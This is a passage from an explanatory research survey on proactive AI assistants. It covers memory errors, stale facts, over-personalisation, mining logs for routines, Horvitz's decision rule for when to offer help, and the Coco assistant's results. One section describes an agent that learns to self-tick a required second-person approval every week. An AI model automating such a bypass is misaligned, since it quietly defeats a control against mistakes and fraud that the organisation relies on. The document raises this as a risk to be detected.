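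An interaction log can separate what Dana typed from what she only had open, but a summary with only the note that she "worked on a late payment" loses that distinction.

### Mistaking a habit for a preference

People often repeat things they would rather not do. Suppose the accounting site exports columns in the wrong order, so Dana rearranges them every Monday. An assistant could wrongly conclude that she likes to arrange the figures herself, and leave that step to her. Each time she did it again would look like more evidence for that conclusion.

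Software can model what people do without capturing the state of mind behind it. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others call this the inversion problem, and Zhao and colleagues draw on their argument. Choices are better evidence of preference than repetition. If the site offered two export formats and Dana always picked the same one, the assistant would have some reason to think she preferred it.

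Some participants in Zhao and colleagues' research said that the system's conclusions went too far. One said that several statements were skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break. Another was shown a statement that treated his cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was bad. Such mistakes can lead an assistant to offer unwanted help or try to improve something the user enjoys.

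### Outdated memories

A fact can also become false after the assistant saves it. If Marta, the client's usual finance contact, leaves the company, the memory still looks right because Dana did write to her for months. The error may show only when an email bounces or nobody replies.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested what happens when a memory store contains both the old and new versions of a fact, using public facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. On 468 questions about the current facts, a standard search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Both versions mention the person in the question, so similarity gives no good basis for ranking the newer one first.

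Putting the more recent of the top two results first reduced this to 5%. But the outdated version usually remained among the results and could still mislead the model that wrote the answer. Murshed compared two stores that always returned the same top result but differed in how many old versions they returned with it. When the results showed no dates, the answering models were 30 and 66 percentage points less accurate with the store that returned more old versions.

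Replacing the old fact with the new one avoids the clutter, but only if the system recognises that both concern the same thing. A method that looked for exact matches put the current fact first 97% of the time when mentions used full names, but 17% of the time when later mentions used short forms, such as a surname alone. Office records contain many such variations. For example, Marta may appear under her full name in an email and as "M." in a calendar entry.

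Facts often change without anyone saying so. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant shouldn't recommend a cycle route that week, even though the user hasn't mentioned cycling again.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and used each to test models in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model they tested, got 55% right overall, though newer models may do better. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, Gemini got 92% of the direct questions right but only 30% of the requests that assumed the old fact.

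Those requests are the most similar to an automation. A skill with the instruction "email the totals to Marta" is correct each week only if Marta still has the job. If she has left, an assistant might still email her, even if it could correctly answer "Does Marta still work there?"

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that reviews older memories whenever new information arrives and marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain. It checks related facts too, so news of a house move can prompt it to review the user's commute. GPT-4o mini scored 68% overall with the prototype and 9% without it. The prototype was much better at rejecting requests based on outdated facts, but still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

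### Preferences in the wrong setting

A preference can be real and current but not apply to the task at hand. Dana may want short, informal messages from her assistant but a formal tone in emails to a client. If the assistant wrote to the client informally, it would be applying her preference in the wrong place.

One form of this problem is over-personalisation, in which an assistant uses what it remembers when it shouldn't. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. Some questions had nothing to do with the person's interests, some invited the model to agree with a false claim, and others checked whether it kept returning to the same personal details. Adding memory reduced scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system.

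Some drop was almost inevitable, since a model with no memories can't bring them up, but the size of the drop is striking. On questions entirely unrelated to the memories, GPT-4o mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory and 38 with the worst memory system. Systems that built elaborate profiles tended to do worse than simple search. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the memories, which helped only partly and often made the assistant worse at using relevant memories.

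*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user has the same preference and makes the same request in both situations, but the preference should affect the answer in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version they have enough credit for it, and in the other they can afford only coffee from a self-service urn. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

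When the eight models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations correctly in only 4% to 18% of pairs and used the preference both times in 71% to 92%. The researchers excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one drink for someone alone and another for someone with company, though a user might find them helpful. They also used invented situations and had another language model judge the answers, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in daily use.

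Models did better when they could choose from four prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66% of pairs when choosing a reply and 9% when writing its own. Models can often pick out the right response even when they don't produce it. Lu and colleagues found that better prompting only partly helped. A stricter instruction to check whether a preference applied raised GPT-6 Astra's success in written answers from 18% to 27%.

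*BenchPreS* (2026) similarly found that neither prompting nor stronger reasoning was enough to stop models from using unsuitable preferences. When models did leave one out, they often first listed the stored preferences, considered whether each suited the recipient and the task, and explicitly ruled out those that didn't.

An assistant can reduce the risk by storing the setting with the preference. For example, "Dana likes informal messages" becomes "Dana likes informal messages from her assistant". *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes models that apply one user's preferences to other people or to a shared decision, so the setting can also include who else is involved. In the user profiles built for *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), 18 of 56 preferences about how an assistant should behave differed between work and personal life. The profiles are fictional, so the proportion among real users could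 be quite different.

### Evidence, dates and user review

Linking each proposition to its evidence makes mistakes easier to find and correct. GUM keeps these links, and so does Coco, the desktop assistant that Shao, Bian and colleagues built partly on GUM in *Deep Personalization* (2026). If Dana asks why the assistant thinks the client has a new finance contact, it can show her the email from the ninth Monday, and she will remember that the usual contact was on leave.

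Links can also help an assistant correct conclusions that depend on other conclusions. If "Marta is the finance contact" is out of date, so is "send payment questions to Marta". *PACMI* (2026) proposes following such links whenever new evidence arrives, and sets out a test with 100 cases in which one memory supports a second, which supports a third. It is hard to remove everything that depended on the old fact without removing memories that merely resemble it.

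In Computer History, which soon deletes the events, such a link could usually lead only to a summary.

Expiry dates deal with facts that are likely to change, but they are hard to set. GUM keeps old propositions but reduces their weight in searches by the formula e^(−2 × decay score × age in days), with the decay score scaled to run from 0 to 1. Even with a decay score of 0.1, a week-old proposition keeps only about 25% of its weight, and a four-week-old one less than 1%. That suits an assistant that helps with current tasks, but it doesn't suit weekly jobs well, and it suits quarterly ones even less. In one example, the paper also gives long-lasting facts a high decay score, even though the formula makes propositions with high scores fade faster.

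For routines, counting missed repetitions would work better than counting days. The assistant could ask Dana about a weekly job after she had skipped it two or three times, and about a quarterly one after she had missed it once. It also needs to recheck facts such as a contact's name when related information changes, since Marta could leave the day after the last check.

Users can correct an assistant's model of them if they can see it. GUM lets people read, edit, delete and add propositions. Computer History lets them open and delete its summaries, but there are far too many to check routinely, since those from a full working day would take about two hours to read.

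A list of short propositions would be quicker to check, but still a chore. If an assistant wrote 40 a day and 76% were true, Dana would have to find about ten false ones every day, many of them plausible. In GUM's five-day test, two of the five participants sometimes forgot the system was running. One participant wanted to hide propositions about their own abilities, even accurate ones, and see only the suggestions.

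*What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research showing that people often have an incomplete idea of what an assistant remembers and are surprised by what it has kept. *MemoSync* (2026) studied how software developers manage an agent's memory over four sessions. It counted how often they viewed, approved and edited entries, and compared what they thought the agent had used with what it had actually used. A similar study of people who receive dozens of new entries a day would be useful, because people who are willing to review a few memories may not keep checking when there are many more.

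It is therefore unrealistic to expect most people to review everything routinely. An assistant could instead ask about a proposition just before relying on it, starting with those that would do the most harm if wrong. Before writing the invoice skill, it could ask Dana to confirm the recipient's address, showing her the emails it came from, and ask why she once left out an invoice. She could answer both questions in under a minute.

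## Finding routines worth automating

An assistant may have recorded that Marta is the client's finance contact but not have detected that emailing her is the last step of a job Dana does every Monday. To find that job, the assistant has to recognise the same work in records from different weeks. It then has to judge whether automating the job would save more time than it takes.

### Eager

*Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes an early program that looked for repeated work without being told to. It ran in the background on the Macintosh and monitored what people did in HyperCard, a program for making stacks of linked cards. When it detected that the user was applying the same steps to one item after another, it offered to finish the rest.

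After each action, Eager searched the history for a similar one. It treated two actions as similar if they used the same command and their objects followed a regular pattern, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, or the same line on cards 2 and 3. In one example, a user copied words 2 to 3 of one message's subject line and then words 2 to 5 of the next. HyperCard also reported the number of words in each line, so Eager could infer that the user was copying everything from the second word to the last.

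Eager treated the second similar action as the start of a second round, and compared each new action with the corresponding one in the first round. If every pair fitted a pattern, an icon appeared, and Eager highlighted in green what it predicted the user would choose next. If the user did something else, Eager revised its program. If the user clicked the icon, Eager completed the loop.

Cypher gave three repetitive tasks to each of seven people who knew nothing about Eager. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when people changed their method partway through or corrected small mistakes. It could do this because it needed exact matches only for major commands, such as pasting and typing, and counted any route to the same card as the same step.

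Six of the seven users used the icon, but all seven were uncomfortable when Eager took over, so Cypher made Eager save a copy of the user's work before starting and added a mode that paused before each action. Eager had also sometimes appeared after a simple, meaningless pattern, so Cypher made it wait for two complete rounds of a pattern, or three if the pattern was very simple.

Eager wouldn't have found Dana's job. It couldn't handle repetitions spread over time, steps that depended on a condition, or steps the user had to decide. If a single action didn't match, it didn't detect a loop. Cypher accepted these limits because a program that allows for exceptions has to check far more possible patterns.

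### Mining a log for routines

Many companies use robotic process automation, software that follows a script to click and type in office programs. Someone first has to find the tasks worth scripting, often by interviewing staff or watching them work. Robotic process mining looks for those tasks in a log of what people do on the screen.

*Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) sets out a complete method for finding routines to automate in spreadsheets and web browsers. In its main example, an employee copies students' details from a spreadsheet into a web form, one student at a time.

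The method starts by removing logged actions that had no lasting effect, such as copying a cell and never pasting it. It also ignores values that change each time, such as a student's name, and keeps their location, such as column A or the "Full Name" field. Otherwise, copying two students' names would look like two unrelated actions.

Next, the method cuts the log into segments, each of which should contain one complete task. The log doesn't show where one student's record ends and the next begins, so the method maps which actions follow which and looks for loops. In the example, "Submit" leads back to "New Record", so the method cuts the log between them. It also removes entries that the employee typed and then replaced within the same task.

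The third stage looks for actions that occur in the same order in many segments, even if other actions come between them. The support of a sequence is the share of segments that contain it:

support = segments containing the sequence ÷ all segments

Many of these sequences overlap. The method ranks them, for example by length or by how much of the log they cover, and keeps the best one. It then removes that sequence from the log and searches again.

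A frequent sequence may still be impossible to automate. Leno and colleagues give the example of someone who fills in the same web form 100 times with details from phone calls. Software can't take over this task because it has no way to obtain the details.

The fourth stage therefore tests whether software could reproduce each step. Clicking and pasting always pass. Typing passes only if the method can find a rule that produces the new text from earlier values. The rule might change a date from 11/04/1986 to 11-04-1986, or mark students from Australia as domestic and everyone else as international. The method defines a routine's automatability as the share of its steps that pass.

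Finally, the method merges routines that move the same data in a different order, such as copying the phone number before the name.

Leno and colleagues tested this method on 13 logs. It did well on the 11 whose routines they already knew, but nine of those were computer-generated, and one of the researchers had recorded the other two under strict guidelines. The last two logs came from University of Melbourne employees processing scholarship applications in their usual way. The method found five routines in one log, which the employee confirmed were correct. It found no correct routines in the other, because the employee kept switching between worksheets.

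In *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation*, De Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli (2025) used a real company's log to test several methods for finding routines. One version of the Leno method ranks sequences by frequency, and 85% of the routines it found didn't match any of the recorded work. Another research group's method put all the work into a single routine.

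De Leoni and colleagues did better with a simpler approach. A person lists the actions that complete a job, such as saving a file or sending an email. The software cuts the log after each of these actions and groups segments that contain similar numbers of each action. The resulting routines closely matched the company's real ones.

However, the researchers had first removed unfinished attempts, which left 6,142 of 13,001 recorded jobs. They also used only kinds of job that people had done at least 100 times, and Dana would need almost two years to do hers that many times. She sends emails all day, so if she answered another message halfway through the invoices, cutting the log after every sent email would split the job in two.

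### Support in Dana's case

Suppose the software has correctly picked out Dana's 12 invoice jobs. The usual sequence is to export the invoices, total all of them and email the sheet to Marta. Ten of the 12 jobs contain this sequence, so its support (the share of jobs that contain it) is 10/12, or 0.83. That is high, but the other two Mondays are the ones when Dana used her judgement.

Leno and colleagues kept only sequences with a support of at least 0.1. Each of Dana's exceptions happened once, which gives a support of 0.08, so the software would discard both.

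With different settings, the exceptions might not show up. If the software ignores the recipient's address because it is a value that can change, the Monday with the stand-in looks like any other. If it allows extra actions within a sequence, a sequence that includes removing a disputed invoice still matches the routine. Support then rises to 12 out of 12, and the job appears to need no judgement.

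Cleaning the log can also remove evidence. Dana may have typed Marta's address on the ninth Monday, seen a notice that Marta was on leave, and replaced the address with the stand-in's. The software would delete the first address as a mistake, and the log would no longer show the correction, which is the best sign that Dana made a decision.

The automatability test is more helpful here because it identifies steps without a rule, which are good places for an agent to stop and ask the user. The software can find a rule for calculating the total, but probably not for deciding when to leave out an invoice.

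Software that has only 12 Mondays to learn from might find a false rule. If the total was different every week, the rule "when the total is £4,310, write to the stand-in" could fit all 12 Mondays and still be useless, because only one Monday supports it. Software should therefore reject any rule based on a single example.

### What language models add

Older methods compare actions without using their meaning. If an accounting site renames its "Export" button "Download", the recorded sequence of actions changes even though the job is the same. A language model can recognise that both buttons get last week's invoices.

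In *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows*, Verma and Counts (2026) tested how well GPT-4o could interpret such actions. They gave it the recorded clicks and typing from 2,022 web tasks. The model first described the actions in ordinary language and then inferred the task. In 86% of cases, its answer was closer in meaning to the correct task than to any other task in the set.

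The model's descriptions lost some details. In one task, the user had to add four personal care items to a new shopping list, but the description left out the number and added "shower essentials". The test was also easier than finding a routine, because each recording contained one complete task. The log must use informative names, because the model can interpret "ClickLayoutRibbon" but not "Action1".

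Language models may also help to decide where a task starts and ends. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC that learns from the user's browsing. The researchers compared fixed rules for dividing and summarising the browsing record with a language model that made those decisions. Two people judged the results for 50 browsing sessions without knowing which method had produced them, and rated the model's as more accurate and coherent.

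In a separate test, the agent ordered items from a company catalogue. It succeeded about 75% of the time without help and about 99% of the time with 48 procedures written from records of earlier orders. This suggests that such procedures can be very useful, but the records came from successful runs by agents, which lack the interruptions and abandoned attempts in a person's work.

Language models are less reliable at counting and timing. In *Activity Frames*, Iyamu (2026) recorded his own computer use and asked two models questions about it, such as how long he had spent in his main app. When the models answered from their own summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 66% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 80%. Both got 98% right when they read a record compiled by ordinary code.

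The comparison favoured that record because it already listed the minutes spent in each app. Still, some of the errors were large. One summary gave 144 minutes in a code editor as about seven hours. Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to rely on them for this, since ordinary code can count repetitions and measure time, leaving the model to decide which steps mean the same thing. In Computer History, this code would have to run before the app deletes the events.

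### Routines in past chats

An assistant can also look for routines in what people have asked it to do, as Gemini may soon do. *AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes skills from chats. It relies on the user's messages and treats the assistant's replies only as context, so that it doesn't mistake the assistant's ideas for the user's wishes. Its instructions tell the model to skip one-off requests, remove details specific to one case, and include steps only if the user specified them.

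Chats can contain reasons that a log of clicks lacks. Dana might write, "Leave out the March invoice, the client is disputing it." A model could infer a rule about disputed invoices from this. But her chats cover only the parts of the job she asks for help with.

AutoSkill's instructions also don't require a request to appear more than once. The model judges from the wording whether a request is likely to be useful again. It can therefore learn a lasting rule from one message, but it could also save something that Dana wanted only that day.

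### Discovery and execution

An agent that finds a task may not be able to do it. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tested always-on agents in a simulated workplace, where they had to find tasks that needed doing and then do them. GPT-6.1 Sol found almost 99% of the tasks, but the two GPT-6 models in the test made the required kind of change on only 65% and 53% of the tasks they found. Most of the marks they lost were for stopping to ask, though that would be the right thing to do with a disputed invoice.

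AutoBuddy's tasks were waiting to be done, whereas an assistant has to infer a routine from past behaviour. None of these studies gave a language model months of a real person's activity and checked how many of the routines it reported were genuine. That would be the most relevant test for a feature like Computer History.

### When an automation pays for itself

Even a genuine routine may not be worth automating. Suppose that Dana's job takes 12 minutes, checking the agent's work takes three, and setting up the automation takes 40. The time to break even is:

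weeks to break even = set-up time ÷ (task time − review time)

The automation saves nine minutes a week, and 40 ÷ 9 is about 4.4, so it pays for itself in the fifth week.

Suppose the agent sends the totals to the wrong person, and Dana spends three hours fixing the mistake. That cancels 20 weeks of net savings. Over a year, the automation saves her just over seven hours if nothing goes wrong. With two such emails it saves her about an hour, and with three she loses nearly two hours.

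About one Monday in six is unusual. If the agent got all of those wrong and Dana didn't notice, she would lose three hours about every six weeks and save only 54 minutes. The automation saves time only if she misses a mistake less than once every 20 weeks, so her three-minute check would have to catch more than 70% of the agent's mistakes. It would have to catch even more once set-up and correction time are included.

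The answer also depends on how accurately the assistant times the task. Leno and colleagues point out that a recorded duration can be too long because people do other things in the middle. If an assistant almost tripled the time, as the summary of Iyamu's day did, it would put Dana's job at about 35 minutes. The automation would then appear to make up for its setup time in the second week.

Automation takes much longer to recover its setup time when a job is infrequent. A quarterly job with the same times would break even on its fifth run, a year after the first. This further weakens the case for inferring routines that people haven't noticed, unless the jobs are long.

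An assistant that wrote a good skill by itself could cut the set-up time. If Dana needed only ten minutes to read and test it, she would break even in the second week. A wrong email would still do as much harm, so for a job like hers, avoiding mistakes matters more than shortening set-up.

### Meaningless repetition

Most repetition on a computer isn't a routine. Iyamu looked for sequences of at least three actions that occurred at least three times in 51 days of his recorded activity. These sequences contained 83% of all his actions, but most were things like typing, returning to a field and typing again. Sequences that involved at least two different named things, such as two buttons, contained only 9% of his actions.

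Even the 9% includes a lot of trivial repetition. The most common sequence was a three-step loop for writing a message, which occurred 181 times. But Iyamu counted only unbroken sequences, so he may have missed longer jobs with interruptions, such as Dana's. The figures also describe only one person's work.

Some sequences recur by chance, so an assistant should compare how often one action follows another with how often the second action happens in general. Suppose Dana opened a news site soon after emailing the invoice totals on nine of the 12 Mondays, so that it looks like the routine's last step, with a support of 0.75. If she opens the site after 70% of all the emails she sends, it would follow the invoice email on about eight of the 12 Mondays anyway.

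Coincidences become more likely as the assistant checks more sequences. If it checks 1,000 unrelated sequences, and each has a 1% chance of looking like a routine, it will report about ten false routines. One remedy is to find routines in one period and see whether they continue in the next. When Iyamu did this, routines from his first 40 active days accounted for 7.7% of his actions in the last 11, compared with 8.6% in the first 40. So most of the repetition he had found was real, although the test doesn't show whether it was worth automating.

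An assistant that waits for more examples is also more likely to see exceptions to the routine. If one Monday in six is unusual, there is a 58% chance that an assistant that has seen only three Mondays has seen no exceptions. Three repetitions may therefore be enough to recognise a job without being enough to conclude that it is always the same.

### Work away from the computer

Work away from the computer appears in a log only as a gap. Iyamu's software labels such gaps as unknown so that an agent reading the log doesn't treat them as idle time.

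A check that finds nothing wrong is much harder to detect from a log than a change, such as Dana leaving out an invoice after a phone call. She might compare the total with a paper delivery note every week before sending the email. When they agree, she changes nothing, and the log shows only a two-minute pause. An automation built from the log would leave out the check, which wouldn't matter until the first week the figures disagreed. Before automating a job, an assistant should ask about pauses that regularly come before an important step.

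### Automating a bad habit

People also repeat things they shouldn't do. Suppose Dana's company requires a second person to approve the totals, but her manager is always busy on Mondays, so she ticks the approval box herself on all 12 Mondays. The step has a support of 1, and software can easily reproduce it. By both measures it is an ideal step to automate, even though it bypasses a check against mistakes and fraud.

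Automation could make this habit worse. Dana may feel uneasy each time she ticks the box and might eventually raise the problem, but an agent would tick it every week without anyone thinking about it. If she shared the skill with colleagues, they would adopt the habit too, perhaps without knowing the rule exists.

Workarounds, such as Dana's weekly rearranging of the exported columns, are less serious but can also cause trouble. An agent could do this for her, but changing a setting on the accounting site might make the step unnecessary. And if the site's developers later corrected the column order, an agent that kept rearranging the columns would make it wrong again.

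The most common way of doing a job isn't necessarily the best. When Leno and colleagues find several equivalent versions of a routine, they keep the shortest and use frequency only to break ties. This is reasonable because they compare only versions that contain the same actions and move the same data. If an assistant compared versions without requiring this, the shortest might be one in which somebody skipped a check.

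To recognise a bad habit, an assistant needs information from outside the record, such as the company's written procedure or an explanation from the user. It could ask Dana what a step is for, especially if it involves an approval, a payment or someone else's data. She might not admit to breaking a rule, but the question would at least make her consider whether she wanted the agent to break it every week.

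Sometimes the assistant should suggest a better method instead of an automation. Cypher proposed in 1991 that if Eager detected someone doing a task the long way, it could guide them through a shortcut. For Dana's columns, a useful suggestion would be to change the export setting, which would take her a minute and make the automation unnecessary.

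## Deciding whether and when to make an offer

Even after an assistant has found Dana's invoice job and expects that automating it would save time, it has to decide whether to tell her. An unwanted offer wastes her attention, but if the assistant never mentions the job, she gets nothing in return for letting it record her work.

### Horvitz's rule

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposes that an assistant, which is usually unsure what the user wants, should estimate the probability that the user has a particular goal and choose the option with the best result on average.

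Call that probability p. The average result of an option, its expected value, is:

expected value = p × value if the user has the goal + (1 − p) × value if the user doesn't

Suppose Dana opens the accounting site on a Monday. The assistant can stay silent, offer to do the invoices, or do them and email the client without asking.

| Option | Value if Dana wants this | Value if she doesn't | Expected value |
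|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.2 | p − 0.2 |
| Act | 1 | −9 | 10p − 9 |

If Dana wants the job done, asking first is slightly worse than acting because she has to answer. If she doesn't want it done, answering takes her a moment, but an unwanted email to the client could take hours to put right.

Asking is better than silence when p − 0.2 is more than 0, so the assistant should ask once p is above 0.20. Acting is better than asking when 10p − 9 is more than p − 0.2, so the assistant should act without asking only once p is above 8.8 ÷ 9, or about 0.98. If it couldn't ask, it would compare acting only with silence and would act once p was above 0.90. Having the option to ask, at a penalty of only 0.2, therefore raises the threshold for acting.

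Both thresholds come from the same formula:

threshold = extra harm if wrong ÷ (extra harm if wrong + extra benefit if right)

If the assistant is wrong, acting does 8.8 units more harm than asking. If it is right, acting does only 0.2 units more good, so the assistant should be very confident before it acts without asking.

The values in the table are examples, and a developer or user would have to choose the real ones. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, especially near the upper threshold. Suppose the assistant's confidence is 0.99 but it is right only 90% of the time. Acting would then have an average value of 0, compared with 0.7 for asking. The confidence scores of General User Models added little in testing, so an assistant that relies on similar scores should almost always ask.

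The values also change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, and that failing to help does more harm when they are in a hurry. If the harm of asking Dana a needless question were 0.8 on a busy morning instead of 0.2, the threshold for asking would rise from 0.20 to 0.50.

Horvitz applied the rule in LookOut, a program that read a user's open email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. Users could set the two probability thresholds separating these actions. If LookOut couldn't identify a date, it opened the calendar to the most likely week. An assistant that can't account for Dana's exceptions could likewise offer to prepare the spreadsheet but leave the email to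 her.

### The Office Assistant

The best-known example of badly timed help is the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, the animated paperclip often called Clippy. It was partly based on research by Horvitz's group, which had built models to estimate what help a user needed and whether they would mind an interruption.

Horvitz says in *Lumiere Project* that Microsoft used the group's models only when someone asked the character for help. The Office team wrote fairly simple rules for when it should appear with a tip. The researchers heard about this plan and worried that it would distract people.

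The prototypes from Horvitz's group had a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more" and changed the threshold for making an offer. Offers appeared in a small window that didn't interrupt typing, and the window closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it. Horvitz was describing a decision that went against his own group, and nobody knows whether users would have preferred its version. Still, a slider would let Dana get fewer offers without turning the feature off.

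### Choosing the moment

Even a useful offer can come at a bad time. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long emails than short ones before they opened the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer about long ones.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of suggestions during real work. For five days, 15 professional programmers used a code editor that suggested improvements to their code unprompted. The suggestions came at three points: when a programmer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, when they rejected an edit it had proposed, and after they made a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history.

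The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that followed a commit but dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, such as after a declined edit. They took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for an answer they had requested.

Timing may not explain all of this. The editor offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help with something the programmer had just refused, which might have been unwelcome at any time. The answers that programmers requested may also have dealt with harder problems.

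Relevance seems to matter as well as timing. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), a one-week trial of unprompted writing help, people felt the timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that guides people through practical tasks step by step. Three of the 20 participants reported needless interruptions but didn't mind them much, because most were early reminders about the right task.

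An offer to automate a weekly job is easier to time than help with a task in progress, because it can wait. If the offer came a week late, Dana would spend only nine more minutes doing the job by hand. The assistant could let her send the invoice email and then mention the automation in one line that she can come back to later. Computer History can list a suggested skill in its timeline, which avoids an interruption, but Dana may not see the suggestion unless she opens the timeline.

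Other offers are urgent. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a phone notification that an airline has cancelled the user's flight. The agent looks for other flights, checks them against the user's schedule, and presents a plan for approval. That offer would justify interrupting almost anything the user was doing.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most tests of these assistants report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of offers that the user wanted, and recall is how often the assistant made an offer when the user wanted one.

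F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose Dana would have welcomed help ten times in a week. The assistant makes 15 offers, six of them on those occasions, so Dana gets nine unwanted offers and misses out on help four times. The assistant's precision is 6/15, or 0.4; its recall is 6/10, or 0.6; and its F1 is 0.48.

F1 also gives the number of errors for each wanted offer:

errors per wanted offer = 2 × (1 − F1) ÷ F1

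An F1 of 0.48 means about 2.2 errors for each wanted offer, which matches Dana's 13 errors for six wanted offers. The score doesn't show how many of the errors were interruptions and how many were missed opportunities. It also counts the two equally, although Dana might care much more about one than the other. Macro F1 is the average of each user's F1 score.

### How Coco learns when to help

Shao and colleagues designed Coco to learn when a particular person wants help. A model called the observer agent runs on the user's computer and looks at recent screenshots, clicks, typing and its notes on earlier activity. Every few seconds, it records what the user is doing, what they are probably trying to achieve, whether to offer help, and why.

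If the answer is yes, a second agent prepares the help. This agent usually runs on a larger model in the cloud, so some of the user's information can still leave the computer. The user sees a small pop-up with a short description and a button labelled "Help me with this". The full suggestion appears only if they click the button.

Coco learns from implicit feedback, which means it infers what a user wants from their behaviour. It treats an offer as correct if the user clicks the button, and as a mistake if they dismiss the pop-up or let it disappear.

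An assistant that learned only from these reactions could avoid every rejection by never making an offer, so Coco also searches its record for opportunities it missed. It looks for signs that the user later needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck, or asking another AI tool. It needs at least three observations as evidence and is instructed to ignore one-off problems such as a typo.

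Coco then looks for the earliest moment when it could have recognised the need from what had happened by then. For example, if Dana kept doing the invoices by hand and eventually asked ChatGPT to total them, Coco might conclude that it should have offered help on an earlier Monday. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a guess about what she would have wanted, but her response to a later offer can correct it.

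The model rewrites its output for each mistake, and the corrected examples become training data. Shao and colleagues tried two ways of using them. The first, LoRA, adds a small set of adjustable numbers to the model and trains only those. The second, prompt evolution, keeps up to 50 written rules in the observer agent's instructions. After each batch of examples, the model analyzes its errors, then adds, edits or deletes rules.

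An advantage of written rules is that users can read them. Coco's desktop app shows proposed preferences with the examples they are based on, and applies a change only after the user approves it.

### Coco's results

To test Coco without recording real people, Shao and colleagues built OSWorld-Persona from 108 recorded sessions of computer tasks. They invented four users with different attitudes toward being helped, and used another model, Kimi K2.6, to label whether a given user would want an offer at a given moment. This produced 3,279 labels, and they kept 1,000 of them for testing.

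Qwen3.5-9B's macro F1 rose from 0.19 without adaptation to 0.46 with LoRA and 0.48 with prompt evolution. Giving the model the true description of each user's general attitude raised it only to 0.39, so learning from examples worked better. The other two models tested reached at most 0.43 and 0.35.

Based on the number of labels of each kind, an assistant that made an offer at every opportunity would score 0.44, higher than four of the six adapted versions. The table compares this score with the results for Qwen3.5-9B and prompt evolution.

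| Invented user | Share of moments when they wanted help | F1 before adapting | F1 after adapting | F1 if always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Delegates whole tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants guidance when stuck | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts to edit | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Almost all the improvement came from the two users who often wanted help, and constant offers would have scored even better for both. For the user who wanted guidance only when stuck, Coco did much better than constant offers, but no better than it had before adapting.

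F1 makes constant offers look better than they are because it doesn't count the times when an assistant is right to stay silent. When those are included, Coco made the right decision 78% of the time with prompt evolution, compared with 35% for always offering and 65% for never offering, so it had learned something about timing. But its false-alarm rate also rose fivefold, from 5% to 25%, although Shao and colleagues describe it as slightly higher.

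Ten people then used Coco with prompt evolution for a week of their normal computer work. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a wanted offer, and a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as an unwanted one. If someone asked Coco for help when it hadn't offered any, that counted as a missed offer.

Macro F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. For a user with the average score, the number of unwanted or missed offers for each wanted offer received would have fallen from about eight to just under two. Six of the ten people received no offers they rated as helpful on the first day, but all six received some later.

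One of the researchers also used Coco for a week and examined the rules it learned from them. By the second day, Coco had learned to offer help when a "TODO" was visible in a document. By the fifth, it helped when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned not to interrupt when they were adding material they had already checked.

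Nobody in the study used a version of Coco that didn't adapt, so part of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco. The score would also have risen if people had lost interest in asking Coco for help, because there would have been fewer missed offers to count.

### Recognising when there is nothing to do

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick out useful tasks from a realistic mixture of activity. It contains 100 sequences of phone and computer screenshots, with about 32 screenshots in each, and pairs every sequence with three user profiles. In one example, someone chats with a friend about a weekend meal, and a good assistant would suggest booking a table. Every sequence includes irrelevant screens, such as idle scrolling, and some contain nothing else. Three people labelled the tasks in each sequence, and the benchmark includes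 those that at least two of them identified.

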